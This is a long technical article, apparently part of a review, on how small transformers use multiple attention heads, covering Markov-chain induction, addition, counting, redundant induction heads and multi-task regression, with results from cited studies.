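The MLP multiplies the key vector by three, adds the current symbol, which the residual stream still holds, and subtracts the oldest symbol. It must first identify the oldest symbol, which always has more than two thirds of the total weight, while any other symbol has less than one third. A ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) can therefore remove everything below a threshold between the two. LayerNorm then rescales what is left to a standard size.

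The "two layers" in this last construction are only the attention layers. The proof uses three MLP layers between them, or two if LayerNorm also acts on the queries and keys, whereas a standard transformer has one MLP there.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads in each layer before the last | Total heads for *k* = 8 | Needed besides attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per distance | 2 | *k* | 9 | Nothing |
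| Doubling window | log₂(*k* + 1), rounded up, plus 1 | 1 | 5 | Nothing |
| Packing, three layers | 3 | 1 | 3 | LayerNorm |
| Packing, two heads at once | 2 | 2 | 3 | LayerNorm |
| Packing, query from the MLP | 2 | 1 | 2 | LayerNorm and ReLU |

Packing saves heads and width but needs more numerical precision. With five symbols, the three packing constructions need a residual width of 33 for any order *k*, whereas using one head per distance needs 59 at *k* = 8. At *k* = 8, the most recent symbol receives only 1/3,280 of the first layer's attention, while the oldest receives two thirds. The guaranteed separation between the vectors of two different contexts shrinks like $3^{-k}$, so the number of bits per parameter has to grow in proportion to *k*.

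### What trained models learn

These constructions show which algorithms a transformer can implement with a given number of heads. There is less evidence about which of them it learns, which depends on training.

Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained attention-only models with three heads per layer on chains of order 2. The models improved in steps, with long plateaus first at a strategy that used no context and then at one that used only the last symbol, before reaching the best possible prediction. Models with a single head never did better than using the last symbol. The lower bound doesn't explain this failure because it doesn't rule out any models for *k* = 2. Either training didn't reach an existing solution, or one-head attention-only models have a limit that the theorem doesn't capture.

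Rajaraman and colleagues trained standard transformers, which have MLPs and LayerNorm, for longer, and these learned much higher orders with one head per layer. On chains of two symbols, two-layer models learned orders up to 4 and three-layer models learned orders up to 8, the highest order tested. An attention-only model that met the theorem's assumption couldn't form the matching head at order 4 with two one-head layers, or at order 6 with three. The nonlinear parts therefore probably matter, but a low loss doesn't show which algorithm the models used.

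Attention patterns give a better idea of what a trained model computes. *What One Cannot, Two Can* includes attention maps from a two-layer, one-head model trained on order-3 chains. In the first layer, attention rises steadily from one step back to three steps back and is zero beyond that, as the packing construction predicts. The second layer attends roughly to the positions with matching contexts. The maps don't show whether the MLP reconstructs the query vector as predicted. The paper's proof about gradient descent doesn't show this either, because it covers only order-1 chains, with training limited to the position weights and one attention scale, and assumes that the MLP already works.

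A transformer with LayerNorm, an MLP and two first-layer heads could handle *k* = 2 either by packing the context or by using one head per distance. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained such a transformer on chains of five symbols, and one first-layer head copied the symbol one step back while the other copied the symbol two steps back. They found the same division in simplified attention-only models. But in at least one of those, the first-layer heads were initialized as copying heads, so its final state is weak evidence of which solution training tends to produce.

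The second layer in these models often gave some weight to partial matches as well as exact ones. In the example sequence, eleven positions have a full two-symbol context before them. Three of those contexts match A B exactly, three match it in one place and five don't match at all. If each matching symbol multiplies a position's weight by 5, the weights are 25, 5 and 1. Each symbol's share of the total weight is then about 53% for C, 34% for A and 14% for B. These figures are close to the best prediction of 50%, 33% and 17%, whereas exact counting gave B a probability of zero.

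D'Angelo and colleagues proved that a two-layer attention-only circuit with *k* copying heads can compute this softer estimate, which approaches exact counting as the multiplier grows. Their trained models spread attention over partial matches when the sequence had no special starting token. When the sequence had a starting token and the contexts' probabilities were unrelated, the models attended to exact matches and to the starting token, which in effect adds a constant to every count. Both kinds of model had the same number of heads and the same copying step but learned different ways of smoothing.

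The models also adapted to the data. When D'Angelo and colleagues generated chains in which contexts with the same most recent symbol had similar next-symbol probabilities, partial matches became more informative. The models then used partial matches even with a starting token, and gave more weight to agreement on the most recent symbol than on the older one.

If a model has more first-layer heads than the order of the chain requires, some can stay idle. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer model whose first-layer heads can attend anywhere in a fixed window of recent symbols. They proved that if there are at least as many heads as positions in the window, each head whose output the model uses ends up copying the symbol at one position. In their run with three heads on a chain of order 2, the first two heads learned to copy the two relevant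 symbols, while the third stayed near its starting weights and the feed-forward layer did not use its output.

The proof can't explain how heads come to specialize, because it assumes starting weights that already make each head favor a different position. It also assumes that the feed-forward layer, the first attention layer and the second attention layer are trained one after another, although Chen and colleagues report similar results from training them together.

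A model with enough heads to match *k* symbols may not match all *k*. According to Chen and colleagues, the feed-forward layer selects the set of positions that best balances information about the next symbol against how rarely that set matches exactly. When all contexts are equally common, each extra symbol makes exact matches rarer by a factor equal to the size of the alphabet, so the model includes it only if it multiplies the information by more than that factor. With a five-symbol alphabet, a second symbol would have to raise the information more than fivefold. Otherwise the model uses a shorter context, and a head that could have supplied the extra symbol goes unused.

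## Adding and counting with different numbers of heads

Each digit of a sum depends on several pairs of digits, so a transformer that adds numbers has to move information from several positions to one, as the Markov chain models did. It could use a separate head for each pair or one head for several. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez trained one-layer models with an MLP to continue strings such as "54321+77779=" with the six digits of the answer. They compared models with two, three and four heads.

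The models wrote the highest digit first, so they had to work out from the question whether a carry would come from columns they hadn't written yet. People usually start with the units, so that each carry is ready when they need it.

### The parts of a sum

Quirke and Barez break the work on each digit pair into three small jobs:

- *Base add* finds the last digit of the pair's sum and ignores any carry.
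- *Make carry* checks whether the sum is 10 or more.
- *Make nine* checks whether the sum is exactly 9. Such a pair creates no carry of its own, but it passes on any carry it receives.

The sum 23461 + 31574 = 055035 uses all three.

| Column | Digit pair | Base add | Makes a carry? | Sums to 9? | Receives a carry? | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousands | 2 + 3 | 5 | No | No | No | 5 |
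| Thousands | 3 + 1 | 4 | No | No | Yes | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 | 9 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Tens | 6 + 7 | 3 | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| Units | 1 + 4 | 5 | No | No | No | 5 |

To write the thousands digit, the model needs the base add of the thousands pair (4), the fact that the hundreds pair sums to 9, and the carry from the tens. The carry passes through the hundreds and turns the 4 into a 5. The base add has ten possible values, the hundreds pair has three possible states (carry, nine or neither), and the tens either carry or don't, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP stores the right digit for each combination, but they didn't test this.

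Three pairs of digits aren't always enough to compute an answer digit. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the hundreds and tens pairs both sum to 9, and the carry comes from the units. A model that reads only the thousands, hundreds and tens can't determine that the thousands digit should be 1. The one-layer models had high loss on sums like this, where a carry passes through two or more nines.

### Two, three and four heads

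With three heads, each head attended to one digit pair at a time and moved to the next pair with each new answer digit. The three patterns didn't overlap. Removing any head raised the loss, and the heads did different jobs. On questions without carries, removing the base-add head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to about 0.08. A test set without carries would therefore have made those two heads look unimportant.

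The two-head model also learned to add, but a single head attended to several digit pairs at once, which Quirke and Barez take as a sign that the head combined several tasks. In the four-head model, two heads had the same attention pattern, but removing either raised the loss. The fourth head therefore probably shared an existing task, or repeated it at half strength, rather than adding a new algorithm.

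Quirke and Barez analyzed the three-head model in detail because its jobs were the easiest to tell apart. The neat match between heads and jobs is therefore partly due to their choice of model.

### Accuracy with one to six heads

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of heads. They trained one-layer models of width 512 on addition, multiplication by a single digit, and division. They also trained the multiplication model to write its answers in reverse, units digit first.

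The second column of the table gives the expected accuracy on random five-digit sums, not a measured one. It assumes that every head reads exactly one digit pair for each answer digit and that the model guesses "no carry" when those pairs don't determine the carry.

| Heads | Addition if each head read one pair | Addition | Multiplication, highest digit first | Multiplication, units first | Division |
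|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 89.1% | 66.2% | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 87% | 98.7% | 85.3% | 96.3% | 86.2% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 89.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 100% | 90.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 91.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 91.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

In all four tasks, most of the improvement came from the second and third heads. Qiu and colleagues conclude from attention maps of the multiplication models that heads combine several jobs when there are fewer than three, and several heads do the same job when there are more than three.

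The addition results support the first conclusion. If each head read only one pair, a one-head model would have no information about carries from lower columns and would get fewer than one in ten random sums right. The one-head model got 89.1% right, so its head must have read several pairs. The three-head model also did slightly better than one pair per head would allow, which suggests that its heads were less specialized than they look in the attention maps.

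The second conclusion has less support. Qiu and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a three-head multiplication model and found that each had a main job. Removing the head that multiplies the current digit raised the loss on that job to 5.6, compared with 0.3 and 0.6 for the other two. They don't report the same test for models with four or more heads. In those models, heads that seem to do the same job could be copies, or they could split the job, as heads do in the four-head addition model.

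Extra heads did little for multiplication with the highest digit first, which stayed near 91%. Reversing the answer helped more because a digit that the model has already written contains information about the carry. In 57257 × 2 = 114514, for example, the model has already written the tens digit, 1, when it reaches the hundreds digit. Since 5 × 2 = 10 ends in 0, the units must have carried 1 to the tens. The tens therefore total 11 and carry 1 to the hundreds, where 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The model needs only a few nearby digits, however far the carry has traveled.

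### More heads or another layer

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, looked for a model that could also handle long chains of carries. Their one-layer model with three heads failed on 12,621 of a million five-digit questions. Increasing the number of heads in that layer to four or five didn't reduce the loss, and neither did using two layers with two heads each. Two layers with three heads each reduced it, and most of these models made fewer than ten mistakes per million questions.

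The deeper models label each digit pair as "carry", "no carry" or "uncertain" (the pair sums to 9). An uncertain pair takes the label of the pair below it, and this repeats until no pair is uncertain. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the units carry, so all three columns carry. This is a different algorithm from the 60-combination lookup, and it came with an extra layer rather than extra heads. The second layer can use labels that the first has already computed.

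The 100% that Qiu and colleagues report for one layer with four heads can be consistent with this, because they tested 10,000 random questions, few of which contain long chains. A model that always read four pairs would get only four or five of the 10,000 wrong, which rounds to 100%. Quirke and colleagues deliberately added long chains to their training data.

Quirke and colleagues trained 46 models, of which 27 were accurate and could add, either alone or together with subtraction. An automated search found the same subtasks in the same order in all 27. The head that performed each subtask varied, and in some models two heads at the same position shared one. In a six-digit model that both adds and subtracts, three heads together passed on the borrow in subtraction. Changing any one of them had almost no effect, but changing all three changed the answer digit every time. In the eight-digit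 version, a single head passed on the borrow. Because heads can be redundant, the map of useful heads, which Quirke and colleagues had built by removing heads individually, left out some of those that pass on the borrow. A model that kept only the heads and MLP layers on the map lost much of its accuracy on subtraction until they restored about ten of the missing components.

### Adding with a single head

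With the right answer format and training, one head is enough even for much longer numbers. Papailiopoulos maintains a public ranking of the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The eight smallest trained models on it all have one layer and one head, and the smallest has 62 parameters. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a 57-parameter model that writes the units digit first and got all 10,010 test sums right. An early version had two heads of size 3, and replacing them with one head of size 5 made much smaller models possible.

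The ranking rewards small models, so it favors few heads, and its results show what one head can do rather than what a larger model would learn. They also show that addition doesn't need one head for each digit pair. One hand-built two-layer model weights columns by powers of ten. A head can use such weights to read many pairs at once, much as the packed Markov contexts used powers of three. In the example above, the columns below the thousands have pair sums of 9, 13 and 5. Giving each column a tenth of the weight of the one above it yields 9 + 1.3 + 0.05 = 10.35, which is at least 10, so a carry reaches the thousands. As in the Markov models, this method needs high numerical precision.

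### Counting with one head

Transformers with the same number of heads can also use different algorithms to count. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) trained one-layer, one-head models to output how often each symbol occurs in a 10-symbol sequence drawn from an alphabet of 32.

When the sequence began with a special start marker, the head could compare symbols directly. The share of attention that a symbol gave to the marker depended on how many copies of that symbol there were, and an MLP with a single hidden unit could read the count from that share. Without the marker this method failed, because the attention weights add up to 1 whatever the count is. Models without the marker came close to 100% accuracy only when both the width and the number of hidden units exceeded the number of symbols, which lets the model mix all the symbols into one tally and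 use the MLP to look up the entry it needs. The start marker and the size of the MLP therefore influenced which algorithm was available, even though every model had one head.

### Sixteen heads that count the same thing

Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, used many heads on an even simpler task. The model reads a string of 0s, 1s and 2s in any order, followed by an equals sign. Ignoring the 2s, it must write 4 if there are more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, then an end-of-sequence marker. The model has one attention layer and no MLP or positional embeddings. They trained it on strings with up to 100 of each digit and tested it on strings with 151 to 200 each of 0s and 1s.

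One head of size 1 can solve this task. In a construction by Zsámboki and colleagues, each token is represented by a single number, for example 10 for 0, 11 for 1 and 0 for 2. The equals sign attends strongly to the 0s and 1s and almost ignores the 2s, so the head's output is a weighted average between 10 and 11. The 1s get somewhat more attention than the 0s, so equal numbers of each give about 10.73, and a higher output means there are more 1s. Once the model has written 4 or 5, that token attends to itself and produces 100, which makes the output layer end the sequence.

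Training rarely finds a solution this small. With a width of 1, none of 650 single-head models separated the two cases perfectly, and only 0.6% separated at least 98% of test strings. With a width of 32 and a head size still of 1, 17 of 100 models were perfect and 74 reached 98%. Training heads together didn't make individual heads better. At a width of 2, 9.7% of heads trained alone reached 98%, but only 2.0% of heads trained in groups of 64 did. However, 2.0% of 64 is more than one head per model on average, so a large group still had more chances of containing a good head.

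For their main analysis, Zsámboki and colleagues used a model of width 32 with 16 heads of size 2, which almost always reached near-perfect accuracy.

### Three ways to measure a group of heads

Zsámboki and colleagues scored each group of heads in three ways:

- *Learned accuracy* is the model's accuracy under keep-only ablation, with the other heads set to zero and the output layer unchanged.
- *ROC AUC* measures whether the group ranks strings correctly. It takes the logit that the group gives to one answer, say 4, and asks how often a random string whose answer is 4 gets a higher value than a random string whose answer is 5. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing. Zsámboki and colleagues compute this for both answers and use the higher value.
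- *Separation accuracy* ignores the model's output layer. The experimenter fits a new linear classifier to the heads' outputs on the training strings and measures its accuracy on the test strings.

A made-up example shows how these can differ. Suppose two heads affect only the logit for 4, and the logit for 5 is always 0, so the model writes 4 whenever the logit for 4 is positive.

| | Logit for 4 when there are more 1s | Logit for 4 otherwise | Learned accuracy | ROC AUC | Separation accuracy |
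|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A alone | 5 | 3 | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Head B alone | −3 | −5 | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Both heads | 2 | −2 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

Each head's output contains the answer, but head A alone always makes the model write 4 and head B alone always makes it write 5. The model needs both heads because their biases cancel.

The trained heads behaved much like this. About half had a separation accuracy above 98%, about 40% were close to chance, and a few were in between. Yet all but one had a learned accuracy of 50%, and only two pairs of heads exceeded 80%. Groups of three or four heads were enough for nearly perfect separation accuracy, and their ROC AUC was only slightly lower. Good learned accuracy required most of the heads, and perfect accuracy required all 16.

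The successful heads all gave about equal attention to 0s and 1s and less than a tenth as much to 2s. Their outputs therefore fell along a line between a point for 0 and a point for 1, and the position on the line showed which digit was more common. Some failed heads gave one digit thousands of times more attention than the other, so their outputs collapsed to a single point. Others attended to the 2s, which added noise. When Zsámboki and colleagues overwrote the attention weights so that a head ignored the 2s and treated 0s and 1s about equally, all the heads performed nearly perfectly, so the failed heads had usable values but poor attention patterns.

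### Why the model needs heads that hold the same information

Zsámboki and colleagues explain the heads' biases toward 4 or 5 as a side effect of balancing two jobs, choosing the answer and ending the sequence. The model uses the same output layer to choose between 4 and 5 at the equals sign and to choose the end marker at the answer. Within a single head, the logits for 4, 5 and the end marker kept about the same ranking at both positions, but the balance shifted toward the end marker after the answer. Ending the sequence is easy, and 46% of heads could do it perfectly alone.

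The explanation is plausible, but Zsámboki and colleagues didn't train a model without the end marker to see whether the biases disappeared. The biases may also have survived training because the loss depends only on the sum of the heads' contributions. A bias in one head doesn't raise the loss if another head cancels it, as happens with the average labels in the two-head regression models. The output layer's weights barely changed during training, so some of the biases could come from the random starting weights.

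The gap also varied between runs. In one of three more runs with different seeds, either of two pairs of heads was enough to get all 16 test strings right without the other heads. In the other two runs, no pair was enough.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters here too. If we replaced head B in the example with its average output of −4, the logits would be 1 and −1, and the model would be right every time. Zsámboki and colleagues didn't try mean ablation. The high ROC AUC of small groups of heads suggests that mean ablation would have made far fewer heads look necessary, since ROC AUC also ignores constant biases.

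Heads can therefore hold redundant information even though the output layer depends on them together. Pruning such a model without adjusting its output layer would make most heads seem essential, but fitting a new classifier to the same heads would make most of them seem unnecessary.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports a sharper version of the same pattern in a model with 32 heads in a layer. The experiment copied attention patterns for a number comparison from one prompt format into another. Copying the patterns of any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads gave the right answer in all 50 trials, while copying seven or fewer never did. The even-numbered heads were interchangeable, and the eighth needn't do anything special, because the heads' combined effect could cross a threshold there, as in the earlier made-up example of logits.

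## Induction heads in a model with more heads than it needs

The 16 heads that compared counts held overlapping information, but the model's output layer still needed all of them to get every answer right. Induction heads can overlap more completely. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained transformers with eight heads per layer on a task that one induction head can solve. They removed heads after training, and also trained models in which most heads never worked.

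### Labeling an image from two examples

Each sequence contains two labeled images and then an unlabeled one that matches one of the first two, and the model has to give the matching image's label. In "A 0 B 1 A", for instance, the answer is 0. The images are handwritten characters, which a separate, frozen network turns into vectors. Singh and colleagues used 50 characters and five labels and assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so memorizing which label goes with which character doesn't help. The model has to find the earlier matching image and copy the label that follows it, which is what an induction circuit does.

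The models had two attention layers, a residual width of 64 and no MLPs. During training, accuracy first stalled at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the model had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one. Accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99% on the 78,400 training sequences. The model also handled characters and pairs of labels it hadn't seen in training. When Singh and colleagues cut the first layer's direct connection to the output, accuracy was still 99.98%, so the answer came from the second layer.

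### One strong head and seven weaker ones

Singh and colleagues measured a head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behavior. Head 3 (numbered from 0) developed it first and was the strongest. They then removed heads from the trained model in two ways.

| Active second-layer heads | Accuracy |
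|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the seven weaker heads | almost unchanged |
| All except head 3 | 98–99% |
| Head 3 only | 98% |
| Head 2 only | 75% |
| Head 5 only | 65% |

Keep-only ablation shows that head 3 can do nearly the whole task alone. The weaker heads can also do nearly the whole task together, since removing head 3 does little harm, although the ones in the table fall well short of that individually. Using only single ablations would have suggested that seven heads were idle and that head 3 was barely useful.

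Accuracy doesn't capture everything the extra heads contribute. Head 3 alone got 1,553 training sequences wrong, compared with about eight for the full model. Singh and colleagues also switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and the loss fell with each addition, whether or not they included head 3. The loss can keep falling after the answers are right because it also depends on how confident the model is in them. With two possible labels, a lead of 4 in the logits gives the right label a probability of 98.2%, and a lead of 8 gives it 99.97%. Strengthening any head that adds to the right label's logit therefore lowers the loss, even if the model no longer needs that head. Singh and colleagues didn't use dropout, so it can't explain the redundancy here.

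The heads are not exact copies. To test how well each one copies labels, Singh and colleagues kept only one head at a time and forced it to attend only to the correct label. Under this test, head 3 made only 58 mistakes, so most of its original errors probably came from attending to the wrong place. Head 7 reached only 71% accuracy even with perfect attention. Head 3's remaining mistakes were mostly on two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 almost never missed those two.

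That pattern could mean that later heads learn to fix the mistakes of earlier ones, but the evidence is mixed. On the sequences that head 3 got wrong without any help with its attention, head 5 was right 56% of the time, compared with 65% overall, so those sequences seem to have been harder for other heads too. Singh and colleagues left the question open. The heads seem to perform the same operation, some better than others, with a little specialization in which labels they copy well.

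The training objective may also have encouraged duplication, since Singh and colleagues scored only the last prediction in each sequence. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, trained two-layer transformers with one to eight heads per layer on a similar task, in which a repeated pair follows a run of random tokens. When they scored only the last prediction, most second-layer heads duplicated one another. When they also scored predictions at the random tokens, where the context doesn't help, many heads learned to put more than 90% of their attention from those positions on the first token. Language models are trained on predictions at every token, so heads that have a single function may be a feature of these small experiments.

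### Previous-token heads with several partners

Three of the eight first-layer heads (1, 2 and 5) were previous-token heads. The other five also mattered, but for a different step.

Singh and colleagues separated the first layer's effect on where the second layer attends from its effect on what the second layer copies. They ran the intact model and stored either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors, then removed some first-layer heads and put the stored quantities back. Any damage that remained after they restored the attention patterns must have come through the values, and vice versa.

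| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads therefore guide the second layer's attention through key composition, and the other five help it copy labels through value composition. Olsson and colleagues' account of induction mostly concerns key composition.

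Single ablations were again misleading. When Singh and colleagues removed the previous-token heads one at a time, only head 2 seemed to matter much. When they kept one first-layer head and one second-layer head at a time, with the second layer's values restored, several combinations did better than guessing between the two labels:

- First-layer head 1 could supply induction head 3.
- First-layer head 2 could supply induction heads 1, 2 and 3.
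- First-layer head 5 could supply induction heads 1 and 3.

The best pair, first-layer head 2 with induction head 3, reached 90%. Induction head 3 reached 98% with the whole first layer available, so the other first-layer heads also contributed.

The model has several heads for each step of the induction algorithm, and heads that perform the same step share connections to heads that perform the other step. These links complicate the idea that a larger model contains copies of a smaller model's circuit, since literal copies would be separate pairs, each with its own previous-token head and induction head. The sequence of operations is still the same as in the standard induction circuit.

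### Training with one induction head at a time

Ablating heads after training can't show whether the spare heads helped the model learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes this point about induction heads in general. To find out, researchers have to intervene during training.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced chosen activations with fixed values, or with values calculated from the input, and let gradients flow through the rest of the network as usual. Clamping a head's output to zero produces a model that never had the use of that head but is otherwise identical, including its starting weights. The remaining heads also keep their size, which they wouldn't in a new model that divided the same width among fewer heads. Any difference in learning is therefore due to the missing heads.

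They ran this experiment eight times from the same starting weights, each time leaving only one second-layer head active, a different one in each run. Every run matched the full model's near-perfect training performance, but the sudden improvement came later. The model didn't need the seven extra heads to solve the task, but they sped up learning.

The first layer still had all eight heads in these runs. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with only one head in each layer. That model also formed a complete induction circuit, for sequences with eight labeled items, but it was much wider, with heads of size 2,048.

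The speed-up may come partly from having eight chances of a good starting point, one for each head. Singh and colleagues connect their results to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network already contains small parts that would train well alone. Head 3 fits this idea, because it learned fastest alone and became the strongest head in the full model. But the full model learned faster than head 3 alone, so the heads must also have helped one another learn. When Singh and colleagues trained head 3 with just one other head, the learning curve came close to that of the full model.

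Simple arithmetic suggests how. Singh and colleagues used a toy model in which three learned parts have to multiply together to give a target. Suppose the parts are single numbers, *a* for the previous-token step, *b* for matching and *c* for copying, and training minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

The push on *a* at each step is proportional to $(1 - abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers are 0.1, the push is about 0.01. Clamping *c* to 1 raises it to about 0.1, and clamping *b* as well raises it to 0.9. Each part barely learns until the others work, which produces a long plateau and then a sudden improvement. Suppose two induction heads read from the same previous-token head, so that the output is $a(b_1c_1 + b_2c_2)$. With every number at 0.1, the push on *a* doubles, so the shared previous-token head learns faster and both induction heads benefit. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation,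 but it fits the shared links they found between the layers.

They did use clamps to test whether the real circuit has parts that slow each other's learning. When they supplied perfect first-layer outputs, the sudden improvement came after about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied perfect matching, so that the model only had to learn to copy, the plateau disappeared. They concluded that the previous-token step, matching and copying interact. Muşat and colleagues found the same three parts in the weights of a simplified one-head model. Assuming that every weight starts at zero and only these parts can learn, they proved that copying develops first, then matching, then attention to the previous token, and that the total time grows with the square of the number of labeled items.

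The order in which heads develop is harder to explain. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full model but the third slowest when trained alone, and the two-head runs didn't reproduce the full model's order either. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) shows why simple predictions may fail. In a model with three layers of one head each, any two heads can form an induction circuit. The starting weights determined which pair did, but not always because the winning circuit's own weights started large. Sometimes its success depended on the starting weights of a second circuit that held back a third.

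Extra heads can help training in other tasks too. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) describes models trained on data generated by a single linear attention head, so one head was enough. Performance still improved with more heads, while adding single-head layers gave diminishing returns and could make performance worse.

### Several circuits in sequence or in parallel

In the image-labeling task, the only useful thing a second-layer head can do other than induction is guess between the two labels. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studies a task with more partial solutions. It uses three made-up rules, each of which assigns a label to each of 64 kinds of item. A sequence shows four items labeled by one rule, followed by a new item that isn't among the four, so the model can't copy the answer. It has to work out which rule applies and then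 recall that rule's label for the new item from its weights.

A transformer with two attention layers of one head each, followed by an MLP, went through three circuits in turn.

| Circuit | Attention in the first layer | Attention in the second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the examples | New item to itself | New item to itself | 30–40% |
| Uses only the example labels | New item to the labels | New item to itself | about 75% |
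| Uses items and labels together | Each label to its item | New item to the labels | 100% |

The first circuit amounts to guessing which of the three rules applies. The second does better because labels can rule out answers even if the model doesn't know which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues worked this out for a simpler version with two rules, in which no two items share a label under the same rule. The new item then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears among the examples, it belongs to a different item there, so the other must be right. With 16 items, this happens in 4 of 15 cases, and the model has to guess between the two labels in the rest, so its accuracy is about 63%. Models restricted to the second circuit almost exactly matched the accuracy predicted this way for 8, 16 and 32 items.

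With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly instead of in steps, although the internal change was still abrupt. In both layers, one head attended to the new item, as in the first circuit, and kept doing so. The other head developed the third circuit, but around step 30,000 its attention looked like the second circuit.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained models with 4, 8 and 16 heads, and their accuracy curves were smooth as well. In the four-head model, two heads followed the first circuit and two followed the third. Minegishi and colleagues contrast their results with the redundancy that Singh and colleagues found, but the four-head model seems to show both different circuits and redundancy. Going from one head to two allowed two circuits to exist at once, and going from two to four gave each circuit a second head. The evidence for this division is attention maps, which can't show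 whether two heads in the same circuit are copies or split a role. Minegishi and colleagues show the division only for two and four heads, so the larger models could contain something else.

The head that ignores the examples probably isn't necessary for the final accuracy. When Minegishi and colleagues restricted a one-head model to the third circuit's connections from the start, it reached 100% in a single jump. The multi-head models may keep the other circuit because it was useful early in training and nothing forced the head to change, whereas in a one-head model the third circuit has to replace the first.

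### The algorithm a model ends with and how it gets there

Extra heads affected these models mainly during training. The trained image-labeling model found the matching image and copied its label whether it had one induction head or eight. In the name task and in linear regression, by contrast, adding a second head changed the trained model's algorithm.

The extra heads made a different algorithm possible in the image-labeling model. Singh and colleagues clamped one second-layer head so that it always attended to the wrong label, and left the others free. The model learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one, much like the two-head model in the name task. Without the clamp, they sometimes saw this solution with two labels, but not with more. They suspect that it is harder to learn with more labels because imperfect versions of it don't work reliably across label pairs. A model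 may therefore never learn a solution that its heads can represent.

A difference in how fast models learn can also look like a difference in their algorithms. If an experimenter had stopped all of the image-labeling runs just after the eight-head model's sudden improvement, a slower one-head model would still have been splitting its probability between the two labels in the sequence. The one-head model in the name task also split its probability between the two names, but its single-layer structure gives a reason why more training might not help. The image-labeling model only needed more time. We can't distinguish these cases from an accuracy gap at a fixed number of steps.

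Longer training doesn't always settle whether two models learn the same algorithm, because a model can later replace the one it has learned. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a model's in-context strategy can disappear after long training and give way to a hybrid that relies partly on memorized associations. This happens even though the two strategies share parts of their circuits and the slow development of the hybrid helps the first one emerge. If extra heads speed up such a process, two models with different numbers of heads could be running different algorithms at the same training step while going through the same sequence of algorithms.

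## Several tasks shared among a limited number of heads

The image-labeling models had eight induction heads for one task. When a model has more tasks than heads, some heads must do several tasks, and adding a head may change only how the tasks are divided among the heads.

### Two regression tasks at once

He et al. extended their regression experiments to examples with six input numbers and two labels. The first label depended on the first four numbers and the second on the last four, so the two tasks shared the middle two. The coefficients changed with every prompt, but each label always depended on the same input positions, so a model could store those positions in its weights.

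Each trained head still compared the new input with the examples and copied their labels, but it now had a separate attention scale for each of the six numbers and a separate output weight for each label. The models with one, two, three and four heads each learned a different arrangement.

| Heads | What the trained model did | Attention scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One similarity-weighted average, used for both labels | 0.5 for the shared numbers, 0.42 for the others |
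| 2 | One opposite pair, used for both labels | 0.13 for the shared numbers, 0.12 for the others |
| 3 | Three heads that each contributed to both labels | Different in each head |
| 4 | One opposite pair for each label | About zero for numbers the label doesn't depend on |

The one-head and two-head models use all six numbers to predict both labels. Numbers 5 and 6 are unrelated to the first label, but in any 40 examples they correlate with it slightly by chance, and the model's predictions use these correlations as if they were real. In the single-task error formula, the error from having few examples is proportional to the number of inputs that the gradient step uses, so using six instead of four raises that error by about half.

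In the two-head model, both heads contributed to both tasks. In the models of Chen and colleagues, each head handled one task, but those tasks shared no inputs.

The small-exponent approximation from the single-task case shows what limits two heads. When the layer predicts label *t*, the weight it gives to input number *j* is

$$w_{tj} = \sum_h \mu^h_t\, \omega^h_j$$

where $\mu^h_t$ is head *h*'s output weight for that label and $\omega^h_j$ is its attention scale for that number. Ideally $w_{tj}$ is about 1 if the label depends on the number and 0 if it doesn't. The output weights for each label also have to add up to zero, so that the average label cancels. With two heads, this forces the output weights to be $m_t$ and $-m_t$, and then

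$$w_{tj} = m_t\,(\omega^1_j - \omega^2_j)$$

The two labels can differ only in the overall factor $m_t$, so both use the same mix of inputs.

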